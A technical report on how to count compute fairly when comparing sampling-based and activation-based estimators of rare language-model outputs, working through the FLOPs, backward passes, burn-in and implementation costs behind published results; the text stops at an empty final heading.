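# Counting compute when sampling and activation-based estimators of rare model outputs are compared at equal budget

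## The estimators being compared and the published budget

Low probability estimation means estimating how often a model produces a specified output when that output is too rare to appear in a random sample of practical size. Formally, given a distribution D over inputs, a model M, and a yes-or-no property C of the model's outputs, the task is to estimate the probability that C holds for M(x) when x is drawn at random from D. The obvious method is to run the model on n random inputs and count how often C holds. When the probability is well below 1/n, the count is nearly always zero, so it can't distinguish a probability of 10^-10 from one of 10^-20.

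Safety researchers want something better because rare failures do not always stay rare. Deployment may involve far more inputs than training did, and someone writing jailbreak prompts can make a one-in-a-billion input common. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared four estimators on a common testbed and gave each a budget of 2^16 (65,536) model calls. Equal numbers of calls may not mean equal compute, because the four methods differ in what happens inside a call and in how much work follows the last one.

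A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A forward pass is one run of the model from input to output. During this pass, the model computes activations, which are long vectors of numbers that represent the text at each stage of processing. At the end, it computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means the token is more likely to come next. A backward pass runs the calculation in reverse from an output number, such as one token's logit, and yields a gradient, which measures how much that number would change if each part of the input changed a little. A backward pass requires a forward pass first and adds more compute. A "model call" is one run of the model on one input, and people often count it as one call whether or not a backward pass follows.

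### The testbed

Wu and Hilton used three small transformers with 1, 2 and 4 layers. All three have 512-dimensional activations and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, and were trained on web text and Python code. The models always output the token with the largest logit, so the input determines the output. The rare event is that the model outputs one particular token, the target.

Inputs come from eight distributions. One produces strings of hexadecimal characters (*hex*), another produces runs of English words (*english*), and a third produces lists of pairs in the style of "R for Return" (*icl*, for in-context learning). The other five produce three kinds of Python fragment, Spanish tokens, and the text of a person screaming in capitals. In all eight, each token is an independent draw, so the text is unnatural but the probability of any input is easy to compute. One of the importance samplers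 requires this independence. Wu and Hilton developed their methods on four of the distributions and ran the methods on the other four only after finalising them, with qualitatively the same results.

To get ground truth, they ran each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. Over 24 pairs of model and distribution, that is about 103 billion forward passes (computed here). For each pair, they then picked 256 targets at random from the tokens with measured probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. On the two larger models, *hex* had only 159 and 135 such tokens.

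If an event has probability p and N independent inputs go through the model, the expected number of hits is N × p. For a target at 10^-9, the 2^32 (about four billion) ground-truth samples give only about 4.3 expected hits, too few for a precise reference value. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), which reused the testbed, puts the relative standard error of the reference values at about 48% at 10^-9, 15% at 10^-8 and 4.8% at 10^-7.

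### What each method does with its samples

**Naive Monte Carlo** draws inputs from D, runs a forward pass on each, and reports the fraction for which the target is the model's top output. It needs no gradients, and the only step after the forward passes is counting.

Importance sampling also counts hits, but it draws the inputs from a different distribution that makes the target more likely, then weights each hit to correct for the change. If the new distribution makes an input a thousand times more likely than D does, a hit on that input counts as a thousandth of a hit. The estimate stays correct on average, and with a well-chosen distribution it needs far fewer samples. The compute goes into finding that distribution, and both of the testbed's samplers use gradients to search for it.

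**ITGIS**, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling, keeps the token positions independent and changes only how likely each token is at each position. It works in batches:

1. Draw a batch of inputs from the current distribution and run a forward pass on each, noting any hits and their weights.
2. Run a backward pass from the target's logit on each input, and average the gradients. The average is a linear guess at how much each token in each position helps the target.
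3. Raise the probability of the helpful tokens, and go back to step 1.

The final estimate is the average of the estimates from all the batches. Early batches, drawn before the distribution has improved much, count as much as late ones.

**MHIS**, Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling, does not choose the token at each position independently, since a target may need two tokens to appear together. Its distribution favours whole inputs on which the target's logit is high. MHIS cannot sample from this distribution directly, so it takes a random walk through the space of inputs. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient there to propose a replacement token, runs the model on the changed input, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk converge to the right distribution. The rule also depends on the probability of proposing the reverse change, so MHIS must compute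 a gradient at the new input too. Practitioners discard the early part of the walk, called the burn-in, because it still reflects the arbitrary starting point, but its passes use as much compute as any others.

Both samplers have to find at least one input that produces the target. If they find none, they return zero, as naive Monte Carlo would. Activation extrapolation avoids this search. It runs the model on ordinary inputs from D, fits a distribution to the activations or logits, and estimates the rare probability from that distribution.

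**Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD)** stores the last activation vector before the logits for each of n inputs. For a given target, it chooses a direction in activation space and splits every stored vector into a part along that direction and a remainder. The two parts are uncorrelated by construction, but QLD also treats them as independent, so it can pair any first part with any remainder. This turns n real vectors into n^2 synthetic ones, and the estimate is the fraction of these on which the target would have the highest logit. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work, Hilton (2025) compared this to having a red triangle and a blue circle and adding a blue triangle and a red circle.

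With n = 2^16 there are 2^32 pairs, the same as the number of ground-truth samples. Checking them one by one would be infeasible on a small budget, but sorting the first parts reduces the work to slightly more than linear in n. Neither this work nor the search for the direction, which QLD has to repeat for each target, involves model calls. Wu and Hilton also found that QLD's accuracy levels off as n grows. This is to be expected, because more samples reduce the noise but not the error from falsely assuming independence.

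**GLD**, Gaussian Logit Difference, is the simple baseline of the pair. For each input, it records how far the target's logit falls short of the largest one. It then takes the mean and standard deviation of that gap and estimates how often a draw from a normal distribution with those values would reach zero. Wu and Hilton use a slightly different formula, with four constants fitted across all the targets of a distribution. GLD needs almost no compute beyond the forward passes.

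### The budget in detail

An appendix to the paper describes how each method used its 2^16 calls. The figures are per target, with separate samples for each target.

| Method | Inputs run through the model | Backward passes? | What becomes of the samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITGIS | 2^8 batches of 2^8 = 65,536 | Yes | All batches enter the average |
| MHIS | 1.5 × 2^16 = 98,304 | Yes | First 32,768 discarded as burn-in |
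| QLD | 2^16 = 65,536 | No | Activations stored, then split and recombined |
| GLD | 2^16 = 65,536 | No | Mean and spread of a logit gap |
| Naive Monte Carlo | Not run | – | A constant guess stands in |

MHIS keeps 65,536 samples but runs the model on 98,304 inputs, 50% more. It therefore meets the budget if the budget counts samples that enter the estimate, but exceeds it if the budget counts inputs run through the model. ITGIS and QLD each run the model on 65,536 inputs, but a count of model calls leaves out ITGIS's backward passes and QLD's work on its stored vectors.

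Descriptions of the budget also vary slightly. The paper counts "model calls", while *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a blog post about the paper from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where the work was done, gives the budget as "roughly" 2^16 forward passes. In his talk, Hilton rounded it to about 100,000 forward passes. The rounding is harmless in a talk, but the change of unit matters more because a model call with a gradient takes more compute than a forward pass. A reader who sees only the blog post would not guess that two of the four methods took gradients within the same budget.

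Wu and Hilton chose 2^16 because of the range of target probabilities, and nothing here suggests that they meant to favor one method. They wanted a budget at which naive sampling would almost never produce a positive estimate, and 65,536 is fewer than the 10^5 samples needed on average to produce even the most common target once. They also wanted QLD to have a chance over the whole range, and (2^16)^2 is more than 10^9. By the expected-hits formula, QLD's 2^32 synthetic vectors should include about four hits for a target at 10^-9, if the independence assumption were exactly right (computed here). This is a good rationale for the number of plain random samples and synthetic pairs, but it has no bearing on whether 65,536 calls with gradients use the same compute as 65,536 without.

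### The scores from 2024

Wu and Hilton scored every estimate with the Itakura–Saito loss, p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p is the true probability and q is the estimate. The loss is zero for a perfect estimate, depends only on the ratio p/q, and penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. It is 1.40 for an estimate ten times too high and 6.70 for one ten times too low (computed here). A footnote in ARC's blog post swaps p and q, which would reverse the asymmetry; the paper's version is the one to use. An estimate of zero would have infinite loss, so before scoring they passed each method's outputs through a fitted curve that turns zeros into positive values.

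On the 1-layer model the average losses, lower being better, were:

| Method | Average loss, 1-layer model |
|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 |
| GLD | 2.36 |
| QLD | 1.70 |
| MHIS | 1.55 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 |

Across model sizes, both importance samplers generally beat QLD, QLD beat GLD, and GLD barely beat the constant. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton attribute this to larger models being harder to approximate with a linear function of the tokens, since ITGIS relies on such an approximation. Which sampler did better also depended on the input distribution, with MHIS ahead on *hex* and *icl* and ITGIS far ahead on *spanish*.

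Even the winning estimator was not very accurate, since its loss of 1.37 is equivalent to guessing a little under ten times too high on every target (computed here). The gap that decides between the two families on this model, from MHIS at 1.55 to QLD at 1.70, is also small compared with the 0.79 between QLD and the constant. A different way of counting compute might plausibly close the gap between MHIS and QLD, but it is much less likely to close the one between QLD and the constant.

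These results are from 2024, and at least one has since changed. Parulekar and Liu found a bug in the public QLD code, in the routine that searches for the direction. A tolerance meant to allow tiny violations of a constraint instead caused the routine to mark acceptable points as violations. With the fix, QLD does better than the published figures. Parulekar and Liu also added their own estimator, GA-AMLS (Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting), which moves a population of points through activation space towards the target. Under a scoring rule that treats over- and underestimates about equally, it beat ITGIS, MHIS and QLD on the 1- and 4-layer models. The importance samplers in the 2024 comparison were fairly simple. ARC names more advanced samplers that might have done better, but its researchers did not implement them because they were more interested in activation extrapolation.

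### The constant that stood in for naive Monte Carlo

Naive Monte Carlo is the baseline for the comparison, but it was not run. Wu and Hilton instead report the loss of the best constant guess, which is the same number for every target, and treat it as the performance of naive sampling. In his talk, Hilton called naive sampling at these probabilities "basically just like guessing a constant". This reasoning holds if naive sampling returns zero for every target, because the fitted curve then turns all those zeros into the same positive number, and the best such number is the best constant.

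That leaves the question of whether naive sampling really does return zero for every target. With N = 65,536 the expected-hits formula gives the following, where the chance of at least one hit is 1 − e^(−Np) (computed here):

| True probability | Expected hits | Chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-5 | 0.66 | 48% |
| 10^-6 | 0.066 | 6.3% |
| 10^-7 | 0.0066 | 0.65% |
| 10^-8 | 0.00066 | 0.07% |
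| 10^-9 | 0.000066 | 0.007% |

"Almost never" is right for most of the range but wrong at the top, where a target with probability 10^-5 has close to a 50% chance of appearing at least once. With the 98,304 inputs that MHIS ran, that chance would be 63%.

How much those hits would have helped depends on how the targets are spread over the range. The calculations below are this report's own and assume an even spread on a logarithmic scale from 10^-9 to 10^-5.

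Under the Itakura–Saito loss, the best constant estimate is the mean of the true probabilities, here 1.09 × 10^-6. Its average loss is the logarithm of that mean minus the mean of the logarithms. The mean of the logarithms is ln(10^-7), so the loss is ln(10.9), or 2.38. The published figure for the constant on the 1-layer model is 2.49, so the assumption cannot be badly wrong.

With naive Monte Carlo, 6.1% of targets get at least one hit, averaged over the range, or about 16 in a set of 256. A single hit gives an estimate of 1/65,536, or 1.5 × 10^-5, which is higher than the true value of any target in the set. The raw estimates are therefore all either zero or too high. They still carry information, because targets with hits tend to be more probable, with a mean probability of 4.7 × 10^-6, against 8.5 × 10^-7 for the others. The fitted curve can map zeros to one value and hits to another.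 With both means measured against 10^-7 as before, the loss becomes 0.061 × ln(47.4) + 0.939 × ln(8.48), or 2.24.

So an actual run of naive Monte Carlo would have scored about 0.14 better than the constant, while GLD's published lead over the constant on the 1-layer model is 0.13. This does not show that naive sampling beats GLD, because the 0.14 would shrink if the curve were fitted on a limited set of targets or if the targets were concentrated towards the rare end. But the published numbers give no good reason to rank GLD above naive sampling. QLD and the importance samplers have leads several times larger, so the substitution does not call their advantage into question.

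Parulekar and Liu also omit naive Monte Carlo; their baselines are QLD, ITGIS and MHIS. Either paper could have included it with almost no extra compute, because QLD already runs the model on random draws from the input distribution. The fraction of those draws for which the target ranks first is the naive Monte Carlo estimate.

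## Counting forward and backward passes

A budget counted in model calls ignores the compute used for gradients. Including it requires b, the ratio of the compute for a backward pass to the compute for a forward pass. Running the model on one input then takes 1 forward-equivalent without a gradient and 1 + b with one. For the testbed's two importance samplers, b is about 1 or about 2, depending on a software setting that doesn't affect the estimates.

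### The cost of a gradient

Nearly all the arithmetic in a transformer consists of multiplying vectors by matrices of learned parameters, called weights. For each token, each weight multiplies one number and the product is added to a running sum, which makes two floating-point operations (FLOPs) per parameter. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimate that a forward pass takes about 2N FLOPs per token, plus a smaller term for attention, the step in which token positions exchange information. N is the number of parameters excluding the embeddings, the tables that link tokens to vectors. They estimate that the backward pass takes about twice as many FLOPs, or 4N, so training takes about 6N per token.

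The backward pass costs twice as much because training needs two gradients from every layer. Suppose a layer computes y = Wx, where x is its input and W its weights. The backward pass arrives at this layer with g, the gradient of the final output with respect to y, and computes two products:

- Wᵀg, the gradient with respect to the layer's input, which the layer below needs in order to continue the calculation
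- gxᵀ, the gradient with respect to the weights, which training uses to update W

Each of the two matrix products in the backward pass takes 2 FLOPs per parameter, the same as the forward step, so the backward pass takes twice as much compute as the forward pass. *CWM* (2025), a report on an open model for writing code, derives the factor of two this way. *2BP* (2024), a paper on splitting backpropagation into two stages, describes the same two calculations.

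ITGIS and MHIS never update the weights. They need only the gradient of the target's logit with respect to the input, so they can skip the second product in every layer, which leaves b at about 1. *Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism* (2024), which schedules the two halves of the backward pass separately to keep chips busy during training, gives a more exact figure. Together the halves take twice the compute of a forward pass, but the input half takes slightly more than one forward pass and the weight half slightly less. The difference comes from attention, which multiplies activations by other activations. Both of its backward products are gradients that the layers below need, so an input-gradient method can't skip either.

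Under the formulas of Kaplan and colleagues, attention increases the compute for a forward pass by a fraction of roughly n/(12d), where n is the number of tokens and d is the dimension of the activations. With 29 tokens and 512 dimensions, b is 1.005; with 1,024 tokens, it would be 1.14 for the same model (both calculated for this report). The correction is negligible on the testbed's short inputs.

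The saving is not automatic, because in PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, a model's parameters collect gradients by default. Calling the standard backward routine without turning this off makes b = 2, and half of the result goes unused.

A rough upper limit on b also holds for other architectures. For each addition in the forward pass, the backward pass needs two additions to send the gradient to both inputs. For each multiplication of two numbers, it needs two multiplications and two additions. So b is at most 4 (computed here) for any calculation made of additions and multiplications, however many inputs it has. This makes gradients attractive for searching through text. A 29-token input has about 1.4 million possible single-token substitutions in the testbed's vocabulary. Trying them all would take 1.4 million forward passes, while one backward pass gives a linear estimate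 of the effect of every one.

### The published budgets in forward-equivalents

The conversion is now simple. In multiples of 2^16 forward passes, the published runs cost the following per target, leaving aside any work after the passes (computed here):

| Method | Inputs run | Cost at b = 1 | Cost at b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Monte Carlo, at the nominal budget | 65,536 | 1 | 1 |
| QLD | 65,536 | 1 | 1 |
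| ITGIS | 65,536 | 2 | 3 |
| MHIS | 98,304 | 3 | 4.5 |

With a budget of 2^16 forward-equivalents, ITGIS would get 32,768 samples if a backward pass takes as much compute as a forward pass (b = 1), and 21,845 if it takes twice as much (b = 2). That is 128 or 85 batches instead of 256.

The loss of accuracy might be modest. ITGIS scores each token with a moving average of the gradients, in which each batch counts 0.9 times as much as the one after it, so the average depends mostly on the last ten or twenty batches. ITGIS may also find a good sampling distribution long before batch 256. If so, many of the later gradients are wasted. The last batch's gradient is certainly wasted, since no later batch uses it.

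ITGIS could stop taking gradients after 64 batches and use the rest of its budget for forward passes. At b = 1, this version would process 49,152 inputs for 2^16 forward-equivalents, 50% more than the 32,768 above (computed here). Experiments would be needed to tell whether it would be more accurate. But under a budget that counts only model calls, the change saves nothing, so a researcher using that budget has no reason to try it.

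Mismatched conventions can also appear within a single table. Parulekar and Liu's FLOP figures count only forward passes for ITGIS but both forward and backward passes for MHIS. For the 2-layer model, they give MHIS three times the FLOPs of ITGIS. That ratio would result from either b = 1 with the burn-in included or b = 2 with the burn-in left out. Applying the same rule to both methods would reduce the ratio to 1.5 in the first case and 1 in the second (computed here), so at least half of the apparent difference in compute is due to the counting.

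The value of b also depends on which function is differentiated. When Parulekar and Liu compared ways of moving particles for GA-AMLS, they gave the random walk 1,500 steps and the gradient-based alternatives 750, as if a gradient doubled the compute per step. But the version they adopted uses the gradient of a fitted distribution over activations, which doesn't require a backward pass through the language model. Computing this gradient takes a short formula for each of the 512 coordinates, or a few thousand operations in total, while computing the logits for a proposed point takes roughly 5 × 10^7 (computed here). The random walk therefore had nearly twice the compute. Its median loss at its best settings was still 2.1 times that of the gradient-based method at its best settings, so a correct count would only have strengthened the case for the gradient-based method.

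### One step of MHIS

The figures of 3 and 4.5 for MHIS assume that the program never repeats a calculation. In each step of the walk, the program proposes a candidate x′ by changing one token of the current input x, which takes a forward and a backward pass on x. Deciding whether to move to x′ takes a forward pass on x′ to compute its target logit and a backward pass to compute the probability of proposing x from x′. The walk then moves to x′ with probability min(1, r) and otherwise stays at x.

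Substituting the proposal rule into the acceptance ratio that Wu and Hilton give, the probabilities of the old and new tokens under the input distribution cancel (computed here):

r = exp([M(x′) − M(x) + g′(old) − g(new)] / T) × Z / Z′

Here M is the target's logit, g(new) is the gradient entry at x for the new token, and g′(old) is the gradient entry at x′ for the old one. T is the temperature, a tuning constant. Z and Z′ are the normalizing sums for the two sets of proposal probabilities. The passes on x give M(x), g and Z, and the passes on x′ give M(x′), g′ and Z′.

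The program can often reuse earlier passes on x, because unless x started the walk, it was the candidate at an earlier step and the program ran both passes on it then. If the program keeps the results, each step needs one new forward and one new backward pass, or 1 + b forward-equivalents. If it runs the model on x again at every step, each step takes 2(1 + b), and the whole run takes 6 or 9 times 2^16 forward-equivalents instead of 3 or 4.5 times 2^16.

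A program that caches gradients has to store the gradient at every position, because the next step will probably pick a different position. For 29 tokens, this means 14,848 numbers per walk (computed here), which take very little memory. If the program saves only the gradient it has just used, it will have to run the backward pass again when the position changes.

Wu and Hilton write that the ratio is "easy to compute given forward and backward passes at x and x′", which is true of both versions. In describing the algorithm, they do not specify whether the program caches the current state or turns off weight gradients. The published results don't show this either, because the estimates would be the same in any case. Their code is public, so anyone repeating the comparison can find out by counting the passes during a short run. Until someone does, the compute behind the published MHIS results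 could be from 3 to 9 times the nominal budget.

### Burn-in

MHIS runs 32 walks in parallel. Each takes 3,072 steps, and the first 1,024 are burn-in, so a third of the passes contribute nothing to the average. With caching, each step takes 2 forward-equivalents at b = 1 and 3 at b = 2, which comes to 3 and 4.5 per kept sample. MHIS also uses passes on candidates that it then rejects. After a rejection, the walk stays where it is and the current input is counted in the average again.

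The count should include the burn-in for MHIS, because naive Monte Carlo and QLD need no warm-up and can use every input from the first one on. There is a case for leaving it out, since the aim is to compare estimates based on equal numbers of samples. But MHIS can't spread the burn-in over many targets. Its walk converges to a distribution built from one target's logit, so each new target needs a new burn-in.

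The size of the burn-in depends partly on how many walks the hardware runs in parallel. One long walk with the same 1,024 discarded steps would need 66,560 steps to keep 65,536 samples, so burn-in would be 1.5% of the total instead of 33% (computed here). But it would have to take those steps one after another, whereas 32 parallel walks finish in 3,072 rounds. Fewer, longer walks therefore suit a budget counted in passes but take longer to finish. A single walk might also get stuck among similar inputs.

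A fixed burn-in becomes a serious problem if the budget shrinks. With 2^16 forward-equivalents and b = 1, MHIS can run 32,768 inputs, but its published burn-in would use all of them and leave no samples to average. At b = 2 it can run 21,845, and the walks would stop two-thirds of the way through the burn-in. To run MHIS at a true budget of 2^16, a researcher would have to shorten the burn-in or use fewer walks. Keeping the burn-in at a third of the total would leave 21,845 samples at b = 1 or 14,563 at b = 2 (computed here), with less assurance that the samples no longer depended on where the walks started.

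### What one forward pass includes

All these figures take the forward pass as a fixed unit. In a large language model this is reasonable, but the testbed's models are small and their vocabulary is not. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) includes the vocabulary explicitly, adding 2 × (vocabulary size) × d FLOPs per token to the 2N rule. This is the cost of unembedding, the final multiplication that turns an activation vector into one logit for each token. The term fades in importance as models grow. In the 2-layer model, on a 29-token input, it can be larger than everything else (computed here):

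| Part of the forward pass | Calculation | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| The two layers, all positions | 29 × (2 × 6.29 million + attention) | 3.7 × 10^8 |
| Unembedding the last position | 2 × 512 × 48,262 | 4.9 × 10^7 |
| Unembedding every position | 29 times the line above | 1.4 × 10^9 |

Only the last position matters for predicting the next token, and *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025) describes the model as unembedding that position alone. But training uses the predictions at every position, so language model software often computes all of them by default. On the 2-layer model, a forward pass then takes 1.8 × 10^9 FLOPs instead of 4.2 × 10^8, which is 4.3 times as many. The ratio is 6.9 for the 1-layer model and 2.8 for the 4-layer model. QLD stores the vector just before unembedding, so its forward passes skip the unembedding step. On the 2-layer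 model, they use about 12% fewer FLOPs than those of naive Monte Carlo, even when naive Monte Carlo unembeds only the last position (computed here).

The shortcut of two FLOPs per parameter is still ambiguous, because researchers count parameters differently. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings, while the later Chinchilla scaling study included them. The 2-layer model has 6.3 million parameters without its embedding and unembedding tables and 55.7 million with them, so the two estimates differ by a factor of 8.9 (computed here). The smaller estimate is much closer to the compute needed for a pass that avoids waste, because such a pass only looks up 29 rows of the embedding table and uses the unembedding table once.

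The same issue arises with gradients at the input end of the model. Wu and Hilton define the input gradient by treating each token as a one-hot vector of 48,262 numbers, all zero except for a single 1, but the backward pass through the layers ends with only 512 numbers per position. To get a score for each possible token, the program multiplies these numbers by the embedding table, which takes another 4.9 × 10^7 FLOPs per position, or 1.4 × 10^9 for all 29 positions.

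ITGIS can avoid most of this computation. It needs only the average score over a batch of 256 inputs, and because the multiplication is linear, the program can average the short vectors first and expand the result once. The expansion then takes 5.6 × 10^6 FLOPs per input. Expanding every input separately would take nearly four times as many FLOPs as the backward pass through the layers. MHIS cannot use this shortcut because each walk needs its own scores, though for only one position at a time. Each step expands once at x and once at x′, which adds 9.9 × 10^7 FLOPs, a little over a quarter of a forward pass through the layers (all figures computed here).

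A version of ITGIS that unembeds only the last position, skips the weight gradients and expands the gradient once per batch needs about 7.9 × 10^8 FLOPs per input on the 2-layer model. A version that multiplies full one-hot vectors by the embedding table, unembeds every position and collects weight gradients throughout needs about 9.7 × 10^9, or 12 times as many (computed here). Apart from rounding, the two would return the same estimate from the same random draws. The first version's backward pass uses slightly fewer FLOPs than its forward pass, with b at about 0.9, because the forward pass has to compute all 48,262 logits to find the largest, while the backward pass starts from only one.

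### Whether model calls are a good enough unit

This twelvefold spread is a good argument for counting bare model calls. A FLOP count depends partly on how carefully someone wrote the program, and a method should not rank lower because its first implementation was wasteful. Model calls are also easy to count, do not depend on the hardware, and are precise enough for some purposes. Naive Monte Carlo needs 10^9 calls on average to see one hit on a target with probability 10^-9, which is over 15,000 times the published budget of 2^16 calls. If an importance sampler estimates that probability well within the published budget, it is clearly more efficient, whether each of its calls takes as much compute as 1, 3 or 9 forward passes.

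The unit is much less suitable for close comparisons, such as MHIS against QLD on the 1-layer model. It also understates what naive Monte Carlo could do with equal compute on the more common targets in the range. With the 4.5 × 2^16 forward passes that MHIS uses at b = 2, naive sampling would have a 95% chance of hitting a target with probability 10^-5 at least once, up from 48% at the nominal budget. If the targets are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, as in the earlier calculation, the share hit at least once would rise from 6% to 18% (computed here).

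Reporting forward and backward passes separately keeps most of the simplicity of counting model calls. For MHIS with caching, a paper would report 98,304 forward and 98,304 backward passes per target, a third of each for burn-in, and note whether the program computed weight gradients and which positions it unembedded. Readers could then apply the value of b that fits their software.

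## Counting work on stored activations, in operations and in seconds

Counting passes captures most of the compute used by ITGIS and MHIS, but it misses a large part of QLD's. After its 65,536 forward passes, QLD still has to turn a pool of 65,536 stored activation vectors into a probability. Wu and Hilton write that the forward passes dominate QLD's compute. This holds for a single target, where the remaining work can be ignored, but not for their experiment, in which QLD used one pool for all 256 targets of a distribution.

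### QLD after the forward passes

The remaining work has five steps:

1. Compute the mean and covariance of the stored vectors, and use them to re-express each vector in coordinates that all have variance 1 and are uncorrelated with one another. This is called whitening.
2. Find the shortest whitened vector on which the target has the highest logit. This is roughly the least unusual activation that would produce the target, and QLD uses its direction for the split.
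3. Split each whitened vector into a part along that direction, which is a single number, and a remainder.
4. For each remainder, work out which values of that single number would make the target win.
5. Sort the 65,536 numbers and count, by binary search, how many of them fall in each remainder's winning interval.

The search in step 2 starts from some vector and picks a random token whose logit is higher than the target's. It then moves the vector the shortest distance that makes the two logits equal, and repeats. Whenever the target has the highest logit, the search shrinks the vector by 1% and continues. It takes at least 200 steps, and each step compares the target's logit with those of the whole vocabulary.

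Step 4 works because logits are linear in the activation. With the remainder fixed, moving along the chosen direction changes the difference between the target's logit and any other token's logit at a constant rate. Each of the other 48,261 tokens therefore sets either a lower or an upper limit on the single number. The target has the highest logit when that number is between the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit.

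For the testbed's 512 dimensions and 48,262 tokens, the steps take the following FLOPs (computed here):

| Step | Calculation | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance | 2 × 65,536 × 512² | 3.4 × 10^10 |
| Whitening the vectors | 2 × 65,536 × 512² | 3.4 × 10^10 |
| Whitening the unembedding matrix | 2 × 512² × 48,262 | 2.5 × 10^10 |
| Finding the direction | 200 × 2 × 512 × 48,262 | 9.9 × 10^9 |
| Splitting the vectors | 4 × 65,536 × 512 | 1.3 × 10^8 |
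| Acceptance intervals | 2 × 65,536 × 512 × 48,262 | 3.24 × 10^12 |
| Sorting and counting | about 3 × 65,536 × 16 comparisons | 3 × 10^6 |
| Total | | 3.34 × 10^12 |

Computing the acceptance intervals takes 97% of the total work, because finding the limits for each remainder requires multiplying that remainder by the whole unembedding matrix. With the pairing trick, the work grows only slightly faster than the number of samples, but each sample takes about 49 million operations.

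### The published costs

Parulekar and Liu list a cost per target for all four of the estimators they compare. These are the figures for the 2-layer model:

| Method | FLOPs per target | Seconds per target | Left out of the FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| QLD | 3.34 × 10^12 | 1.33 | Forward passes for the pool |
| ITGIS | 2.30 × 10^13 | 72 | Backward passes |
| MHIS | 6.91 × 10^13 | 132 | Neither kind of pass |
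| GA-AMLS | 2.67 × 10^15 | 408 | Forward passes for the pool |

The QLD figure matches the reconstruction above to three digits, but only if the covariance and both whitening steps are counted for every target. QLD needs those steps only once per distribution, though they make up less than 3% of the total. The ITGIS figure comes to 3.5 × 10^8 FLOPs per input, which is what the model's two layers take to process 28 tokens, and the testbed's inputs average 29. Both figures therefore look like theoretical counts of the necessary arithmetic, and the program may have performed more.

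The ITGIS figure also gives the compute for QLD's pool, since both methods run the model forward on 65,536 inputs. For one target, QLD's later steps add 15% to the compute for the forward passes on the 2-layer model, about 29% on the 1-layer model and about 7% on the 4-layer model. In all three cases the forward passes take more compute than the later steps, as Wu and Hilton say. But if 256 targets share the pool on the 2-layer model, each target's share of the forward passes is only 9.0 × 10^10 FLOPs, and its later steps take 37 times as much (computed here).

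As models get larger, their layers grow faster than the unembedding. In a hypothetical model with 7 billion parameters, 4,096-dimensional activations and a 128,000-token vocabulary, running on 29-token inputs, computing QLD's acceptance intervals for one target would add only 0.3% to the FLOPs of the forward passes. If 256 targets shared those passes, each target's intervals would still take two-thirds as many FLOPs as its share of the passes (computed here).

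### Storing the logits instead

QLD doesn't have to repeat the large multiplication for every target. Suppose that on stored sample j, token i has logit L_i and the target has logit L_t. Let a_j be the sample's own part along the chosen direction, and let s_i be the target's gain on token i per unit moved along it. Then token i's limit is

a_j + (L_i − L_t) / s_i

which is a lower limit if s_i is positive and an upper limit if it is negative. None of the logits depend on which token is the target, so a program can compute them once and keep them. Each limit then takes about three operations, namely a subtraction, a multiplication by 1/s_i and a comparison, instead of 1,024.

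This reduces the compute for the acceptance intervals from 3.24 × 10^12 FLOPs per target to 9.5 × 10^9, a factor of 341. If the covariance and whitening are also done only once, total compute per target falls to about 1.9 × 10^10 FLOPs, and the search for the direction accounts for half of it (computed here). The estimate would be the same apart from rounding, so the published figure of 3.34 × 10^12 is specific to one implementation of QLD.

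Storing the logits takes 65,536 × 48,262 × 4 bytes, or 12.7 GB, compared with 134 MB for the activations. A program can avoid storing all the logits at once by finding all 256 directions first, then processing the samples in small blocks. For each block, it computes the logits, updates every target's intervals and discards the logits.

The saving in time would be smaller than 341-fold because a processor also has to move the data. *Where Is VLA Inference Time Spent?*, a 2026 study of models that control robots, uses a standard reference calculation called the roofline, in which the time for an operation is the larger of F/C and W/B. Here F is the number of FLOPs, C is the processor's FLOPs per second, W is the number of bytes moved, and B is the number of bytes the processor can move per second. On a hypothetical GPU with C = 2 × 10^13 and B = 10^12, recomputing the logits takes at least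 0.16 seconds per target if the arithmetic is the limit. Reading 12.7 GB of stored logits takes 0.013 seconds, which is about 13 times faster (computed here).

### QLD against ITGIS under different conventions

In the published FLOPs, QLD appears seven times cheaper than ITGIS. That comparison leaves out QLD's forward passes and ITGIS's backward passes, and putting them back moves the ratio in opposite directions. The figures below use the 2-layer model, with ranges for a backward pass that costs one or two forward passes (computed here):

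| What the count includes | QLD, FLOPs per target | ITGIS, FLOPs per target | ITGIS ÷ QLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 3.34 × 10^12 | 2.30 × 10^13 | 6.9 |
| One target, with QLD's pool | 2.63 × 10^13 | 2.30 × 10^13 | 0.87 |
| One target, with pool and backward passes | 2.63 × 10^13 | 4.6–6.9 × 10^13 | 1.7–2.6 |
| 256 targets sharing the pool | 3.43 × 10^12 | 2.30 × 10^13 | 6.7 |
| 256 targets, with backward passes | 3.43 × 10^12 | 4.6–6.9 × 10^13 | 13–20 |
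| The same, with logits computed once | 1.2 × 10^11 | 4.6–6.9 × 10^13 | 380–560 |

QLD goes from using slightly more compute than ITGIS to using several hundred times less, but neither estimate changes. The second row is the least defensible because it counts all of QLD's work but only part of ITGIS's. Each of the other rows describes a real situation. The third applies to someone who needs a single probability, and one of the last two applies to someone screening many tokens.

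QLD's low compute use doesn't translate directly into accuracy, because its accuracy levels off as its pool grows. It is more useful to ask how well ITGIS would do with the same compute as QLD, 3.43 × 10^12 FLOPs. ITGIS could then process between 3,300 and 4,900 inputs, or 13 to 19 of its 256 batches (computed here). It would have to stop at about the point where its running average of gradients has filled up, so its published accuracy doesn't show how accurate it would be with this much compute.

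### How GA-AMLS spends its FLOPs

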